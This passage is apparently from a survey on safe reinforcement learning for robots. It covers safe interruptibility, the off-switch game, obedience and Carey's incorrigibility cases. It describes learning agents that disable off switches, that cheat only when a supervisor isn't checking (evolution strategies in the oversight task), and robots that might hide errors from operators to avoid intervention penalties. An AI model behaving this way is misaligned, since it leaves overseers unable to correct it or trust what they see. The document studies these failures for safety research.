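All of these results assume a mentor who is present, prompt and competent. The distance rule requires the mentor to answer tens or hundreds of thousands of questions. At ten steps per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. If each answer takes 0.8 seconds, as judgements did in Pong, 32,000 answers take seven hours and 534,000 take almost 119 hours, more than four times as long as the robot runs. Requests from several robots can also arrive together, as they did during the San Francisco blackout.

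The mentor's answer also has to arrive before the learner acts. An arm can usually hold a ring still above the peg while the mentor decides, but a moving car cannot pause the traffic around it, and drivers need a couple of seconds to take over even when an alarm sounds. In tasks like driving, the robot must recognise an unfamiliar situation some seconds before reaching it, which is harder than recognising it on arrival. Saunders and colleagues likewise rule out their method for intrinsically fast tasks.

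Competence matters most, because the learner ends up only as safe as its mentor. If each of the mentor's actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the mentor has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and a learner with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better to avoid the application altogether. They also assume that the mentor follows one fixed rule and sees the same state as the learner. The Waymo assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin did not meet the competence condition.

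The theory also assumes that the robot chooses each action from a short list, but motor commands vary continuously. The theorems therefore fit best when the robot asks which of a few actions to take, such as lifting or lowering, and poorly when a person must guide the whole movement.

### Learning safely without a mentor

A designer can instead let the robot make its mistakes in a simulator, where a snapped peg does no harm. This works only as far as the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people well enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. A robot outside the laboratory will also meet situations that nobody thought to simulate.

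Known limits are more dependable because they work from the first second of training and don't depend on anyone's attention. Examples are the software that kept the surgical robot away from the pegs and the controller that restricts how hard HIL-SERL's arm can push. But a designer has to know each danger beforehand and be able to write it down, which is easy for a speed limit and hard for a rule against upsetting a customer's dog. Some theoretical work assumes that the learner starts with a complete policy known to be safe, so it already knows which choice is safe in the Heaven or Hell problem.

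An automatic shield watches the learning policy and passes control to a backup policy when danger approaches. Xie and colleagues object that the methods they reviewed still depend on a person, because they assume that someone can label any state as safe or unsafe at every step of training. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, a shield that learned from such labels, failed in the game Road Runner when the learner found a case that the labels missed. A shield also needs a backup that works. Braking is a good backup for a car with a clear road behind it, but stopping does not help a robot arm that has already let go of a glass.

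The learner could also decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explores this option because a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale. Its learner may abstain when a situation looks too unfamiliar, and learns only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, provided that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. However, abstaining has to be harmless. A sorting robot can leave a strange object on the belt, but a driverless car that stops at a dark junction may cause harm by stopping.

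Because each of these methods leaves gaps, designers often keep a person as a last resort even when they automate the rest. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning on real robots, trains a second agent alongside the policy to decide when to intervene, which correction to make and when to give control back. A person can still take over if the second agent misses a mistake, but this helps only if the person notices in time and the robot allows itself to be stopped. The off-switch game, a theoretical model of a robot and its supervisor, examines when a robot has reason to allow this.

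## Whether a learning robot has reason to accept being stopped

A stop button causes two separate problems for a robot that learns. Each use of the button changes the experience the robot learns from, so the robot may learn to avoid places where people often stop it, even if it needs to work there. And a robot that chooses actions by their expected results may achieve its goal better by keeping the button from working.

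### How interruptions distort learning

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry but in effect changed the task.

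Their remedy starts with how the computer records a stop. Pressing the button makes the robot follow a substitute policy, such as halting or stepping back from a ledge. The record then shows that the robot halted, not that it tried to carry a box and earned nothing. Whether this is enough depends on the learning rule.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules for learning a value function Q. Both use the same kind of target as HIL-SERL, r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. Q-learning takes a′ to be the action with the highest estimated value in s′, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took there. Without discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best action once outside. Sarsa averages over carrying and halting and gets 0.5, so its robot stays indoors.

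Sarsa needs only a small change, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe-Sarsa. When a person overrides the robot, a′ becomes the action the robot's own policy would have chosen. HIL-SERL also uses the policy's own choice for a′, so a takeover should not by itself raise or lower the value of the steps before it. RECAP's value function learns from how attempts ended, including those a person rescued, so interventions can influence it much as they influence Sarsa.

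Orseau and Armstrong call a learning rule *safely interruptible* if its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again. While people are interrupting, the robot chooses action a with probability

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s),

where π is the learned policy, π_INT is the substitute policy, I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the robot obeys when it does. The definition requires θ to rise towards 1 over time. It cannot simply equal 1 from the start, because a robot that people always stop in some situation never learns what would have happened there.

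This makes the guarantee awkward for an emergency stop. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the button would work about 93 per cent of the time after a million steps. With c = 0.01, it would work 99.9 per cent of the time, but the robot would learn much more slowly about situations where people stop it.

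The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, so they don't cover the irreparable mistakes that a stop button is often meant to prevent. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run that agent.

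El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when several robots learn together, each can learn from the others' interruptions as well as its own. If a person often stops one of two robots that carry a table together, the other may learn to avoid the places where its partner halts.

### Learning rules that avoid the button

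Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every kind of learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and named policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as a doubtful case. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested one such algorithm, evolution strategies, which tries many variants of a policy and moves towards those that collect the most reward. They compared it with Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe-Sarsa on three small simulated tasks.

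- In the off-switch task, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal. A supervisor may freeze it on the way, unless it first makes a detour to disable the off switch.
- In the whisky task, a bottle on the agent's path gives a small reward, but drinking it makes many later moves random.
- In the oversight task, the agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one, and a random event reverses its choice 10 per cent of the time. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more. If the agent enters the real job, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real job, for a reward of −3.

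| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour in the oversight task | Expected reward in the oversight task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real job, cheats everywhere | −2.6 |
| Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated job, cheats everywhere | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses the real job, cheats only there | 2.7 |

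The last column follows from the rules of the task. An agent that always worked honestly and chose the real job would average 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by producing a policy that behaved well whenever the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms cheat where the supervisor can see it and correct the reward.

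The whisky experiment shows that a learning rule which ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage that makes the robot's movements unreliable. Designers can avoid this by recording damage as a change in the world and a stop as a change in the robot's action, but they have to know in advance which events are damage and which are stops. The experiments used tiny environments with programmed supervisors, so they show what behaviour each learning rule tends towards but give little evidence of how quickly a physical robot would learn it.

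### Whether penalising interventions teaches a robot to hide

RLIF gives a reward of −1 when a person steps in, so interventions are part of the task by design. Safe interruptibility offers no protection here because it concerns the choice of the next action, a′, while the penalty is in the reward, r, which every learning rule uses.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, assume that a person is more likely to intervene after a bad action. As long as this holds, a robot that learns to avoid interventions will behave much like one that learns to avoid errors.

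A robot can also avoid interventions by making its errors harder to see. Suppose an operator takes over 90 per cent of the time when the arm presses on a caught ring in plain view, but only 30 per cent of the time when the gripper is turned so that it hides the ring. If each intervention carries a penalty of −1, the average penalties are −0.9 and −0.3. Levelling the ring brings no penalty, so a robot that finds this solution will learn it. But levelling takes a more precise movement than turning the gripper, so the robot may find the turn first, and the learning rule will then reinforce it. This can happen even if the robot has no concept of the operator, because the angle of its gripper correlates with the penalties.

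No experiment appears to have tested whether RLIF teaches a robot to hide its errors, so this concern remains theoretical. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows a related failure experimentally, with an example in which RLIF learned to avoid interventions without completing the task. For instance, a craft that is supposed to land can avoid interventions by never going near the ground. The paper's own method, RIFT, also uses a policy from earlier training to choose among the behaviours that avoid interventions, and it completed the task.

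The oversight task of Langlois and Everitt comes closer to concealment, as does the *Road Runner* learner that found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not prevent its death. But in both cases the overseer was a program and the learner was pursuing a separate reward.

The timing of human interventions makes the problem more plausible. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when a robot's progress stalls, so a robot trained on their interventions could reduce its penalties by appearing to make progress. If the robot is rewarded separately for finishing the task, as in HIL-SERL, activity that doesn't lead to completion earns no reward. But the robot could still benefit from hiding a rough method that eventually succeeds.

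### The off-switch game

Distorted learning can accidentally teach a robot to avoid being stopped. A robot that plans may also have a reason to avoid it, because almost any task is easier to finish if the robot stays switched on. As the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what would give such a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

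The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options.

1. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling the switch.
2. It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off.

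| Robot's move | If the person would switch it off | If the person would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot and the person receive the same payoffs, because the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. Suppose the robot plans to press hard on the ring. With probability 0.8 the ring slides into place, worth +1, and with probability 0.2 the peg bends, worth −2. Pressing at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who never makes a mistake, the person allows the good press and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8.

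Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The theorem resembles the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse. By pressing the switch, the person tells the robot that U is negative, and a robot that aims to do what is best for the person has no reason to prevent that.

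The result depends on the connection between the person's choice and the value of the action. If a wiring fault shut the robot down at random half of the time, waiting would be worth 0.2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

### Supervisors who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e, or 0.8 − 1.2e. This exceeds 0.4, the value of acting at once, only if e is below one third.

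The limit gets tighter as the robot becomes more confident. If further practice raises the probability of a good press from 0.8 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01e, so waiting is better only if the person makes mistakes less than 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think it is always wrong for a robot to act without waiting. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

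People usually make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 1, the person allows the good press 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent. Waiting is still the better choice, with a value of 0.54, even though the person wrongly stops more than a quarter of the good presses.

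Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the particular formulas and allow any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. They show that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers:

- the probability that the action is good
- the average value of a good action
- the average value of a bad one
- the probability that the person chooses correctly when the action is good
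- the same probability when it is bad

Let f be the share of good presses that the supervisor wrongly stops, and m the share of bad presses that the supervisor wrongly allows. In the ring example, waiting beats acting at once if 2f + m is less than 1. A supervisor who stops more than half of the good presses removes the robot's reason to wait, even if they catch every bad one. A supervisor who never stops a good press preserves that reason by catching even an occasional bad one. If that supervisor catches none, the robot is indifferent, so it has no reason to disable the switch even though the supervision protects no one. The robot's incentive to accept supervision therefore doesn't show whether the supervision is useful.

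Few existing measurements could supply these numbers. In the simulated tasks of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. These figures measure how well people corrected the robot. They don't measure how often people were right to step in, which is probably easier to get right than the correction itself.

Designers might try to preserve the robot's incentive to defer by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot deferred more but produced less value, and that the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might do best to disable the switch, find out more and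 then decide for itself.

The game also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting. If each question lowered the person's utility by 0.3, a robot whose supervisor was wrong 10 per cent of the time would gain 0.28 by waiting and lose 0.3, so it would act at once. Such a robot might ask less often without interfering with the switch, but the model has no separate move for that, because acting at once always bypasses the person.

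### What obedience costs

A designer could avoid these calculations by making the robot do whatever it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the drawbacks of this in a repeated game. At each step, the person orders one of several actions, sometimes a poor one, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The robot learns what the person wants from these orders.

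Milli and colleagues measure a robot's advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with following every order. They prove that a robot that has a correct model of the person and acts on its best estimate of what the person wants does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best one. The less reliable the person, the larger the eventual advantage, but the longer the robot takes to reach it, because poor orders are also poor evidence of what the person wants.

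All of this assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose a person wants soup to arrive warm and unspilled, and so orders the robot carrying it to go at medium speed. The robot can go slowly, at medium speed or fast, but its model can represent only a preference for or against speed. No such preference, however strong, makes medium speed the best choice, so the robot concludes that the order was a mistake and goes either fast or slowly.

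Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated games with ten actions and ten relevant features. Robots whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more and still ended up with the full advantage over an always-obedient robot. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

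Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders, for example, and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood almost always follows a first order when its model is adequate. If it would have refused several, its model probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should lean towards obedience for now.

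### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that errors in a robot's programming can remove its reason to accept being stopped. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to serve a person whose preferences it must infer.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot count −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it values both outcomes above 1. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain in the other cases.

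Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot treats the order to stop as evidence about which case applies, but its faulty calculation favours continuing in either case. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about what the person might want are correct.

Carey then makes the robot stop whenever the person orders it to, regardless of what it calculates. The person can now order the safe action and stop the robot if it does anything else. This earns 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes that route and causes the disaster again.

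Carey considers two ways to stop the robot from avoiding the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down at once, so it does no work. If the reward instead exactly equals what the robot would have received by continuing, the robot is indifferent, and even the smallest gain or loss from avoiding the switch determines whether it does so.

The test that Milli and colleagues propose can also fail. Suppose a robot's software confuses two actions, a good one and a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it chooses between them. During the trial period the person always orders the good action and the robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test. It then performs the bad action indefinitely.

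Carey constructed these cases and chose the 10 per cent chance of an error and the loss of 50, so they show that the guarantee can fail but not how often it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly anticipate the point, since they warn that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and name wrong models as future work. Carey still thinks it feasible to use their approach to design robots that accept a stop despite many kinds of error. But a stop button is for when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot's beliefs being right. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and whose code engineers can check rigorously.

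### Overrides outside the learned policy

The learning robots described so far mostly stop because their engineers built the override outside the policy. When an operator moves the 3D mouse in RLIF or HIL-SERL, or a driver turns the wheel in HG-DAgger, the person's commands replace the policy's. The policy outputs only motor commands, none of which can disable the override. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, these robots cannot choose to disable the switch, so their incentives hardly matter. They also have no estimate of U, the value of the robot's action to the person, on which the game's reasoning depends.

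Robot-gated systems such as ThriftyDAgger come closest to proposing an action and waiting, but they request help because a score has passed a threshold, and they do not estimate how reliable the supervisor is.

Driverless cars already show the obedience trade-off. Waymo's cars can reject a remote assistant's suggestion, the discretion Milli and colleagues recommend for a robot with a good model. But the car that passed the school bus in Austin followed its assistant's wrong answer, so it did no better than the advice it got.

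Interruptions can distort what a robot learns whether or not it can reason about its off switch, so this problem affects present robots more directly than the incentive problem does. Incentives will matter more for robots that plan over long periods and can move around, talk to people or change their own software, because these robots have more ways to affect whether a stop works.

An external override also works only in positions where a person can see the problem and act in time, and a policy that learns by trial and error influences which positions the robot reaches. If an arm learns to do its riskiest work quickly, or behind its own gripper, the operator presses the switch too late, even though the switch works. Carey's robot avoided its switch because it calculated that it would gain by doing so. A robot under RLIF's penalty could learn to avoid its switch without that calculation, because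 it received fewer penalties in positions where the operator couldn't intervene in time.
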